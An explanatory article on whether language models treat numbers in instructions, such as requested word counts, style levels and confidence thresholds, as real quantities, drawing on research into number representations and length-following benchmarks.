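# Do language models treat numbers in instructions as real quantities?

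## What it means to treat a number as a quantity

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People direct it with written instructions, called prompts, and many prompts contain numbers. A student asks for a 300-word summary. A marketing team asks for an email with a formality of 7 out of 10. Someone choosing a car tells the model to weigh safety at 0.8 and price at 0.2. A clinic's software includes a prompt telling the model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure, a minimum called a confidence threshold.

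Each of these people expects a change in the number to produce a corresponding change in the text. If 300 becomes 400, the summary should grow by a third. If 7 becomes 8, the email should become slightly more formal, and certainly not less formal. But a model can satisfy the original request even if changing the number wouldn't have these effects. Its training text may have tied "300 words" to three or four paragraphs and "7 out of 10" to "Dear colleagues", with nothing linking 7 to 8 except that both are common. A single output can't show whether the number works as a quantity or only as a label, so researchers change the number and measure how the text changes.

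The way numbers enter a model gives some reason to doubt that it treats them as quantities. A tokenizer splits the prompt into pieces called tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each one, a long list of values learned in training. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes two common ways of splitting numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models take one digit at a time, so "300" arrives as a 3, a 0 and another 0. Newer versions of Meta's Llama, and OpenAI's open models, have a single token for every whole number of up to three digits. According to the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, but not in Llama-3.

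Neither method encodes the number's size in the embedding. The embedding for 153 is learned from the texts in which 153 occurs, and there may be too few of them to show how it differs from 154. Dutulescu and colleagues cite a well-known error, reported in 2024, in which models ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The same error with weights would rank 0.75 above 0.8. But the embedding is only the first step, and a model may well work out magnitude in its later layers. Tokenization is therefore a reason to ask whether models treat numbers as quantities, but it doesn't settle the question.

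### The properties of a working dial

The *control value* is the number in an instruction that is meant to set how much of something the output has. The *readout* is what a researcher measures in the output, such as its word count or a formality score. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "readout" from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A *response curve* plots the average readout against the control value. The readout is averaged because most models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different text each time.

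*BeLLMan* (2025), a paper on congestion in the servers that run language models, reports a test of how closely output length matches the length requested. Several models were asked to summarize 100 research papers in 100 words, then 150, and so on up to 1,000, ten times for each paper. That gave 1,000 outputs per model at each requested length. On a plot of typical output length against requested length, OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to the diagonal, where the two are equal.

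The minimum requirement for a response curve is sensitivity, which means that the readout changes when only the number changes. The next is order, which means that the curve is *monotonic*: a higher control value never gives a lower average readout. A flat line is monotonic, so sensitivity needs a separate test. Many studies of style test nothing beyond order. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, requested humor and five other qualities at levels 0 to 4. A second model, acting as judge, compared the five outputs in pairs, and the researchers checked whether the resulting ranking matched the requested levels. This is a sound test of order, but it doesn't measure the size of the steps, so five texts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 jokes would get full marks.

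A response is *proportional* if equal steps in the control value give equal steps in the readout and, where the scale has a true zero, doubling the control value doubles the readout. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar requirement in its definition of smooth control.

*Target error* is the distance between the readout and the requested value. A model can get the order right and still have a large target error. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested three models (GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) on requests for texts at one of five difficulty levels. Single prompts missed the requested level in 68 to 79 percent of samples. The misses tended to be too easy at levels 1 and 2 and too hard at levels 3 to 5. Such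 errors exaggerate the differences between levels but may still preserve their order. When software measured each draft and sent it back for editing, the models hit the target between 92.5 and 98.8 percent of the time, after fewer than two rounds of edits on average. So the models could produce texts at the requested levels, but usually failed to translate the number into the right text from a single prompt.

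Some papers call a low target error "calibration". In work on confidence, that word means agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, and using it only in that sense is less confusing.

Another property is *resolution*, the smallest difference between two control values that reliably changes the output. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) measured something similar with words instead of numbers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 received requests that architects should spend "slightly", "moderately" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and had to choose the percentage. The ten words tested produced only five different median settings, and "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%. The rank correlation between the strength of the word and the setting was still 0.845, where 1 means the two orders agree completely, so a high rank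 correlation can occur even when resolution is coarse. When a request gave an exact percentage, the model set it exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model only had to copy the number into a form, not write a text that measures 7 on some scale.

The same experiment is relevant to stability, meaning that a control value keeps its effect from one context to the next. When the prompt gave the current share of time as 0% or 5%, strong words moved the setting about 40 percentage points further than weak ones did. At 75%, the model chose 80% for all ten words. This is defensible, since "significantly more" has to mean a smaller increase when there is little room left. That defense doesn't apply to a request for 300 words, which should produce 300 words whatever the topic.

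The last test is how a model behaves at unfamiliar values, such as 1,370 words, 3.7 on a five-point scale, or a value near the end of the range. A sensible response continues the pattern seen at familiar values or points out that the request can't be met. Oddly, Tabach found that when the current share was 89%, the weaker words always produced a change, while several of the stronger ones produced none.

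These properties all concern a single readout, but a text has many. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat a request as a movement through a space whose dimensions are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They split the error into overshooting or undershooting in the requested direction and side effects, which are changes in something the user never mentioned. For example, a longer text may also come out more formal, and the response curve for length can look perfect even when this happens.

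### What each kind of number can claim

We shouldn't expect every number to have all of these properties. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard explanation in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales into four types according to how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry.

On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only names. Stevens's example is the numbers on football players' shirts, which would identify the players just as well if any two were swapped. An *ordinal* scale, such as the scale of mineral hardness, gives only order, so any change that preserves the order leaves it intact. On an *interval* scale equal differences mean equal amounts but the zero is a convention, so 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, and only its unit can be changed,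 as from inches to feet. Counting is the most familiar ratio scale.

"300 words" is a count, with a unit, a true zero and every other property on the list. Interpreting it still requires some conventions. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of requested lengths, counts words in English and characters in Chinese. It also separates "equal to" from "at most" and "at least". The difference matters because a text of 120 words satisfies "at most 300", and a limit sets no target from which to measure an error.

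"Humor 7 out of 10" has no unit until someone chooses a way to measure humor. Until then, the numbers give an order and little else. The step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 2 to 3, and no fact settles how funny a 7 is. Researchers have chosen different measures. For formality, Chang and colleagues used a formula based on parts of speech, with 0 and 1 set by the range they found in a collection of news, social media posts, novels and synopses. Cheng and colleagues used a neural network trained to score formality. A request for "formality 0.7" doesn't specify which measure to use, so when a model misses 0.7 on one of these scales, part of the miss may come from a difference in how formality is measured.

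A weight seems to work as a ratio. If safety is weighted at 0.8 and price at 0.2, safety counts four times as much as price, and weights of 8 and 2 would mean the same. But weights are meant to multiply scores, and a prompt seldom supplies scores for safety and price. The instruction "Weigh safety at 0.8" is even vaguer when no other factor has a weight.

The 75% in the clinic's instruction is a probability. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* places probabilities, along with counts, on what Stevens later called absolute scales, which allow no rescaling. The natural measure of the model's response is the share of questions it declines. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% should never lower that share, but equal increases in the threshold need not raise it by equal amounts, because the size of the rise depends on how hard the questions are. A fairer check is whether, with a 75%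 threshold, at least about 75% of the answers the model gives over many questions are correct.

Statisticians have never fully accepted the four types. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) point out that percentages, which are bounded at 0 and 100, fit none of the types well. They also reject the rule against averaging ordinal data, arguing that the right statistic depends on the question and that forbidden statistics have often given useful results. That seems right for language models too. Researchers can average formality scores or fit a line through them, but a straight line shows equal steps in the scorer's output, which may not be equal steps in formality itself.

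### Five requests for length

With a proper unit, the properties are easy to see apart. Suppose three models get requests for 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and their average outputs are these:

| Words requested | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 220 | 150 |
| 300 | 300 | 260 | 300 |
| 400 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| 500 | 500 | 340 | 450 |

Model A is the ideal. Model B gets the order right, with a rank correlation of 1, and its outputs lie on a straight line. But the line has a slope of 0.4, so asking for 100 more words adds only 40 to the output, and the mean target error is 80 words. Equal steps in the request produce equal steps in the output, but the output is still not proportional to the request, because doubling the request from 100 to 200 words lengthens the output by only 22%.

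Model C has a lower rank correlation, about 0.95, but does better on the other two measures, with a slope of 0.75 for the best-fitting line and a mean error of 50 words. However, it writes the same amount when asked for 100 words as for 200, and the same amount for 300 as for 400. None of those three figures makes this poor resolution obvious, and a smooth curve drawn through the points, like the ones fitted in *BeLLMan*, would hide the plateaus.

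Other scores don't clearly show which of the tied models is better. Zhang and colleagues express each error as a percentage of the requested length, with a plus sign for too long and a minus sign for too short. Because the long texts cancel the short ones, these signed errors average only about +4% for B and −2% for C, which makes both models look excellent. To prevent the canceling, Zhang and colleagues added a score out of 100, which also penalizes short texts more than long ones. B scores about 40 and C about 51, but this preference for C rests partly on a judgment that extra words are easy to delete.

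C is usually better for someone who makes one request and accepts the result, unless the request is for 200 words. B is probably better for a programmer who can study the curve first, because its line is regular enough to correct for. If the line holds between the tested points, the programmer can request 400 words to get 300, or 150 to get 200. This correction doesn't work for C, because none of the five requests produces 200 words. Cheng and colleagues would describe this in terms of the reachable set, the outputs that at least some input can produce. B has a gap too, since getting 500 words from it would take a request for 900, well outside the tested range.

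### Five memorized styles

Suppose two more imaginary models are asked to write at a formality level from 1 to 5, a scale without a unit. One has memorized a writing style for each level and looks up the one it needs. The other uses the number's magnitude to set how formal the text should be. Their outputs at these five levels are identical, so every score in the last example would be identical too, and collecting more samples at the same levels would not help tell the models apart.

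If both models are asked for 3.7, the one that uses magnitude should write something between its outputs for 3 and 4, somewhat closer to 4. The one with memorized styles has none for 3.7, so it may fall back on its style for 3 or 4, or do something erratic. If it reliably picks the style for 4, it is already using magnitude a little, because it has in effect rounded.

Another test is to reverse the formality scale, so that 1 is the most formal and 5 the least. A request for 2 should then produce the style that 4 produced before. A model that has tied the digit 2 to a fairly casual style will keep writing casually. However, a model could also pass by converting 2 into 4 and then looking up the fourth of five memorized styles. Passing therefore shows that the model takes the number's meaning from the scale in the prompt, but not whether it has any levels of formality between those five.

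A scale from 0 to 100 applies both tests at once. The old 3 becomes 50, the old 3.7 becomes 67.5, and 5, which used to request the most formal text, is now near the bottom. The readout should also rise gradually as the requested value goes from 50 to 55, 60 and so on up to 75. If it stays flat and then jumps, the model is still choosing among the five styles. A lookup could still produce the right results, because ratings out of 100 are common in ordinary text and a model may have memorized a few styles for those as well. The lookup becomes the less plausible explanation only after the model handles several such changes, on values and scales it is unlikely to have seen.

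People use these scales loosely too. *Measurement in Science* points out that when a survey asks how strongly someone agrees from 1 to 7, there is no reason to assume that going from 5 to 6 is as big a change of opinion as going from 6 to 7. Research that Tabach reviews suggests that people also tend to agree on the order of vague expressions like "likely" and "almost certain" while attaching quite different numbers to them.

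People's own steps on a humor scale are unequal, so it would be odd to fault a model for unequal steps, or for a 7 that one reader would have called a 6. It is fair to fault a model for getting the order wrong, since people tend to get the order right. The same applies to unfamiliar values, because a person with only a rough idea of what 3 and 4 mean will still put 3.7 between them, and will reverse the scale when told to. An instruction like "300 words" doesn't depend on anyone's sense of a scale, since anyone in doubt can count the words.

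## How numbers are represented inside language models

A model that reads "write 300 words" could represent the 300 as a string, the digit 3 followed by two 0s, or as a magnitude, close to 299 and far below 3,000. Experiments since 2024 suggest that models do both at once, in proportions that vary with the model and the context.

A language model first represents a number as a string of digits, because that is what the tokenizer supplies. Some tokenizers group up to three digits into a token, including Llama 3.1's and, according to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), the one in Microsoft's Phi-4. *Benford's Curse* (2025), which traces numerical errors to the frequency of digits, gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which becomes 271, 828, 1, a point, 828, 459 and 045. Because the grouping starts from the left, the groups don't line up with the thousands, and the token 271 here stands for 2.71 million.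 A request for 1370 words would arrive as 137 and 0, while "1,370" with a comma would arrive as 1, a comma and 370. Dutulescu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that grouping from the left hurts arithmetic and grouping from the right improves it.

### When string and magnitude disagree

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate how similar two numbers are from 0 to 1. They covered every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and left open what "similar" meant. Then they checked how well two measures of distance predicted the ratings. One was the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of digits to insert, delete or replace in order to turn one number into the other. The other was numerical:

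d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

For positive numbers, this is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The numbers 199, 200 and 299 show how far the two measures can disagree:

| Pair | Digits to change | Difference | Numerical distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 200 and 299 | 2 | 99 | 0.331 |
| 199 and 299 | 1 | 100 | 0.334 |

The two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders. Someone who asks for 199 words wants practically the same length as someone who asks for 200, but the strings "199" and "200" share no digits.

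Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, and string distance alone explained about 21%. Together they explained 73%. String distance explained less of the variation (16%) when the prompt wrapped each number in "int()", programmers' notation for a whole number, and more (31%) when it used "str()", the notation for text.

A person might also call 199 and 299 similar, so the ratings alone don't show that the models were confused. In another experiment, which had a right answer, the prompt described a compound needed at about 785 parts per million and offered two test tubes, one with 685 and one with 791. Llama 3.1 8B (8B means 8 billion parameters, the values set in training) chose the tube with the more similar digits in 37% of such cases. The 70B version did so in 11%, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.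 GPT-4o hardly favored similar digits when the task was clear, so learning from text does not inevitably produce a strong tendency to do so.

### Digits on a circle

Language models also represent numbers internally as strings of digits. Each layer of a model computes a long list of values for each token, called a hidden state, and researchers can train a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict something from it. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that place each digit on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours, where 9 is next to 0. From the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, these probes recovered all the digits of a number more than 90% of the time. A probe trained to predict the whole value, on one circle with 2,000 positions, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama 3's tokenizer keeps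 numbers up to 999 whole, so the model must have learned to separate them into digits.

Llama 3 8B also made the kind of mistakes expected of a model that represents numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. When it had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was no more accurate if that digit was the hundreds (92%) than if it was the units (94%). Levy and Geva then edited the hidden states, moving one digit halfway around its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit representations clearly affect the output, but they are probably not the only way the model encodes numbers.

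Other researchers look for periodic patterns in how models encode numbers, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like codes in six models for numbers that appear in ordinary sentences. But *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that such patterns are weak evidence on their own. The researchers found the patterns in every model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An older type of network, the LSTM, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer (the design behind most current models) trained on the same data. Yet a probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings, while it did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

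A language model can represent a number's digits and magnitude together. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the hidden state for a number *a* as a combination of *a* itself and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T, for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The result resembles a spiral staircase, where the angle repeats and so carries information about digits, while the height rises with the number.

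### A compressed scale

Language models may not space numbers evenly in their internal representations. Psychologists have proposed that people perceive magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, and *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) looks for the same scale in language models. The earlier *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) concluded that the spacing is even.

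*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Cacioli measured the distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and later in Qwen 2.5 7B. Logarithmic spacing fitted these distances better than equal spacing in every layer in the main analysis. But a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can still recover values from it. The compression of larger numbers may come from the training text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones, but Cacioli didn't test this by varying the text.

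The number of digits also affects this scale. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, also by Cacioli, all six models represented numbers on either side of 10 and of 100 as farther apart than logarithmic spacing predicts. There was no extra distance at the comparison points, 15 and 150. Llama 3 showed the effect at 10 even though it encodes 9 and 10 as one token each.

If models used this code to control text length, going from 900 to 1,000 words would be a smaller internal step than going from 100 to 200, and they might distinguish long lengths less precisely. This is a guess, because the models Cacioli studied compared quantities and didn't write to a requested length.

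### Editing a number from the inside

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested whether changing a model's internal representation of a quantity changes what the model writes. They studied numeric facts the model recalls, such as birth years and populations, mainly in Llama 2 13B. Each hidden state in this model is a list of 5,120 values, or a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. They asked whether some direction in that space corresponds to a later birth year.

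For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the model's answer and its hidden state at the end of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. Then they applied partial least squares, a form of regression that finds directions along which the hidden states vary together with the answers. The better-known principal component analysis finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, whether or not that variation is related to the answers. If each row of X is a hidden state and y lists the answers, partial least squares looks for a direction w that maximizes the covariance of Xw and y, and then for further directions that add to the prediction. With seven directions, the fit had an R² of 0.91 for birth years, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 for elevation.

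A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Heinzerling and Inui edited it. They added a multiple of one direction to the hidden states, h + αu, in five neighboring layers and at up to four tokens around the name, and let the model finish its answer. They varied the weight α in 80 steps. The table gives some of the answers, with α rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Edit weight | Karl Popper's birth year | Population of Zittau |
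|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

Both columns have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the edit weight. But the output population of Zittau, a German town, soon reaches that of China and then that of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the output jumps to numbers that are common in the training text. The birth years are more reasonable, although they also have plateaus, and they come from the best of six directions for Popper. The worst had a correlation of only 0.39. Across 100 people or places not used to find the directions, the average correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. So the edits mostly get the order right, but the size of the change is often far off.

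The edits also affected other properties. Pushing a birth year later tended to push the death year later, which is reasonable because the two are linked in real life. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, edits moved other properties almost as consistently as the intended one (average correlations of 0.53 for other properties and 0.65 for the intended one). This suggests that several properties share a general direction from small to large.

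Later work supports both findings. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Heinzerling and Inui, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters yes-or-no questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. Edits along the birth-year direction flipped the answers far more often than random edits did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, where Llama 3 8B was already close to guessing, the edits flipped answers little more often than random ones.

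*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that models use shared representations for different numerical attributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did. When example questions and answers about other people or places came before the real question, the models' answers drifted toward the numbers in the examples. The drift was greater with more examples and in smaller models. Prompts often contain several control values, such as 300 words, formality 7 and a weight of 0.8, and it would be worth testing whether these interfere with each other in the same way.

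### From holding a number to acting on it

For a control value to work, a model has to encode how large the value is, compute with it and use the result to guide its writing. The evidence is weaker for each step than for the one before.

A model that encodes numbers in its hidden states may still fail to compute with them correctly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, gave models questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes of the hidden states could tell which number was larger in 94 to 99% of cases. The models answered correctly in only 50 to 70%, and two of them nearly always picked the second number. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 got 94% right, but its hidden states aren't available for probing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that probes could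 often recover the correct digits of an arithmetic answer from the hidden states.

Comparing the probe with the model is a little unfair, because the probe was trained on the task and the model was given only one example. The models already had the information but needed training in using it. When Yuchi and colleagues trained them on the task too, their average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 95%.

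Cacioli found that in Llama 3 8B, the layers that affected comparisons were different from the layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing. Editing the magnitude in an early layer shifted the model's choices about four times as much as random edits did, but in a late layer with much clearer spacing, it shifted them only 1.2 times as much. The model may still use magnitude in the late layers in a way that this simple edit doesn't affect.

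A model that compares numbers perfectly could still fail to follow numeric instructions. It could correctly rank 300 above 200 and still write 250 words for either request. To follow a length request, it must relate the number to some internal signal of how much it has written or will write, and to follow a confidence threshold, it needs a signal of how confident it is. "Formality 7 out of 10" requires a rule for turning 7 into word choices, which a precise internal representation of 7's magnitude doesn't provide. In the editing experiments described here, the measured output was always a number or a choice between answers. The equivalent test for a control value would be to push the hidden state of the 7 toward 9 and measure whether the model writes a more formal email.

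### Is text the wrong medium?

Some researchers doubt that learning from text can produce a reliable grasp of quantity at all. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, start from the fact that descriptions leave things out. "Losses developed badly" says something about an insurer's claims but doesn't contain the figures, and no model can recover figures that the description leaves open. They put a lower limit on the resulting error:

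P(error) ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

Here m is the number of possible answers and η is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after reading the description. If 32 equally likely answers remain out of 1,001, η is 5 and any model must be wrong at least 40% of the time. The model's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model can't get below this limit. The paper also argues that a model's habits with numbers come from prose, and that the confidence it states is only more text.

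All three authors disclose that they are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that develops the kind of system they recommend instead, trained directly on quantitative data. The mathematics is standard, but it covers only information that is missing from the text, and a control value such as "300" appears exactly in the prompt. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that models can be useful for small tasks where the data is in the prompt, so their argument about control values depends mainly on the habits models learn from prose.

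The probing results are mixed. Models trained mostly on text represent birth years in order and encode magnitudes that a probe can read. In Mistral 7B, the probe's typical error was about 2% on simple artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that text conveys no usable sense of quantity. The errors involving test tubes and billions of people in Zittau do support the critics, at least for small models. However, Vandeventer and colleagues themselves grant that training can in principle correct plain inaccuracy, and the increase from 57% to 92% after fine-tuning is an example.

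## How closely output follows a requested length

Length is the easiest control value to test, and the most detailed results come from LIFEBench, published in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues started with 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarize. They gave each task ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and phrased each length three ways: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". They tested 26 models on the resulting 10,800 prompts.

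Their name for the signed percentage error is length deviation (LD):

LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

The length score, their score out of 100, follows from this deviation. For exact targets, the formulas are:

score = 100 × e^(5 × LD), if the text is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD), if the text is on target or too long

With "at most", any text within the limit gets 100, and only excess words cost points. With "at least", only missing words do. Suppose a prompt asks for 300 words and the model writes 250. The deviation is −50/300, or −0.167, so the score for an exact target is 100 × e^(−0.833), about 43. A text of 350 words has a deviation of +0.167 and scores 100 × e^(−0.333), about 72. The same two texts do better under an instruction that they satisfy:

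| Words written | "Equal to 300" | "At most 300" | "At least 300" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43 | 100 | 43 |
| 350 | 72 | 72 | 100 |

### Results by length

On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode (61.3) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). A score of 60 is less bad than it sounds, since a text that is 10% too short gets 61. But the averages hide large differences between short and long requests. These are the average scores of five models at seven of the ten lengths:

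| Words requested | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 58 | 81 | 57 | 47 |
| 64 | 88 | 71 | 74 | 72 | 51 |
| 256 | 79 | 79 | 67 | 70 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 78 | 58 | 37 | 69 | 33 |
| 2,048 | 74 | 53 | 48 | 17 | 9 |
| 4,096 | 67 | 47 | 54 | 4 | 3 |
| 8,192 | 17 | 36 | 39 | 2 | 4 |

GPT-4o has the clearest pattern. In the *BeLLMan* test, its summaries stayed close to the requested length up to 1,000 words, and here its average error at 1,024 words was still only 12%. The error rose to 43% at 2,048 words, 70% at 4,096 and 86% at 8,192. With scores this low, nearly all of these texts must have been too short, so the errors correspond to lengths of about 1,170, 1,230 and 1,150 words. GPT-4o's output length therefore follows the request up to about 1,000 words and then levels off, with no visible increase even when the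 requested length quadruples from 2,048 to 8,192 words.

Most of the other curves have a similar shape, though they level off at different heights. The models are not always accurate at short lengths either. At 16 words, Llama 3.1 8B missed by 146% on average, so many of its texts were more than twice as long as requested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by 131% but still scored 58, so most of its texts must have been fairly close and a few far too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception in the middle of the range. At 1,024 words, it had an average error of 57% and a score of 37, which suggests it mostly wrote too much.

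o3-mini may even have written less when asked for 8,192 words than when asked for 4,096. Its average error rose from 16% at 4,096 words to 66% at 8,192. If nearly all of its texts at 8,192 were too short, they averaged about 2,800 words, compared with at least 3,400 for the smaller request. Yet when the prompt asked for "at least 8,192" words, o3-mini fell only 12% short on average, so its texts averaged at least 7,200 words. It could write texts of that length, but usually didn't when the instruction was "equal to". GPT-4o fell 83% short even with "at least".

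Zhang and colleagues also asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly its maximum output if that was lower. Even in the longest tenth of their outputs, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the requested length. Most of the others stopped far below the maximum their developers advertise. One likely reason is that models lose track of how much they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small models made larger errors in estimating their own output length as the texts grew longer.

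The effect of a requested length is also unstable across tasks and languages. Of the 26 models, 19 scored lowest on summaries. Nearly all models did worse in Chinese than in English, and they were more likely to write too much in Chinese.

### Limits and targets

Scores for "at most" instructions were much higher. Nineteen models averaged above 90, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro averaged 99.9, although it scored only 48.7 on exact targets. GPT-4o scored 100 for every limit of 1,024 words or more.

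These scores correctly measure compliance with a limit, but they don't show that the number had any effect. A program that wrote 50 words in reply to every prompt would exceed the limits of 16 and 32 words but satisfy the other eight. It would average about 83 for "at most", slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B's 82.3, but only about 8 on exact targets. "At least" scores have the opposite weakness, because a program that always wrote 1,000 words would satisfy every minimum up to 512.

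Testing whether a length limit has any effect requires comparing the output with what the model writes without one. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with much newer models. In the benchmark, released in October 2026, models read a packet of documents about a fictional military crisis and write a planning brief. They are told that "the brief must not exceed 3,000 words" and that graders will never see anything beyond that point, so 3,000 is a limit and not a target.

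Of the 660 briefs that twenty models wrote in the main test, 289 were too long, or 44%. Ten of the models went over the limit on average. Seven never did. The table shows some of each:

| Model | Average words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 1,638 to 2,569 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
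| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247 to 3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 2,255 to 8,141 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 of 30 |

Some of the excess may come from the rest of the prompt, which requires twelve sections and a thorough answer. Still, all twenty models got the same prompt, and newer or larger models were not reliably better at staying within the limit. Claude Opus 5 nearly always exceeded it, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

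Without a limit, GPT-6 Astra wrote 7,084 words on average and GPT-5.4 wrote 5,898. With a limit of 3,000 words, they wrote 2,333 and 2,111. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote fewer than 1,800 words without the limit and 2,090 with it. A maximum well above what a model would write anyway should make no difference, so Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have treated the limit partly as a suggested length.

The amount of reasoning also affected length. Under the same limit, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1,584 words at low effort and 2,321 at high effort. GPT-6 Astra's average changed by only about 100 words between low and high effort.

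This comparison tested only one limit, 3,000 words, against no limit, so it can't show whether a limit of 2,000 words would have produced shorter briefs than a limit of 2,500.

### Exact lengths on models of 2026

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The main results cover eleven models, including GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, and Claude Opus 4.8. With the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of answers had the right count, and the average miss was 0.71 words. Given that average, answers to a 12-word request should be easy to tell from answers to an 8-word request, but answers to 8-word and 9-word requests will often be hard to tell apart.

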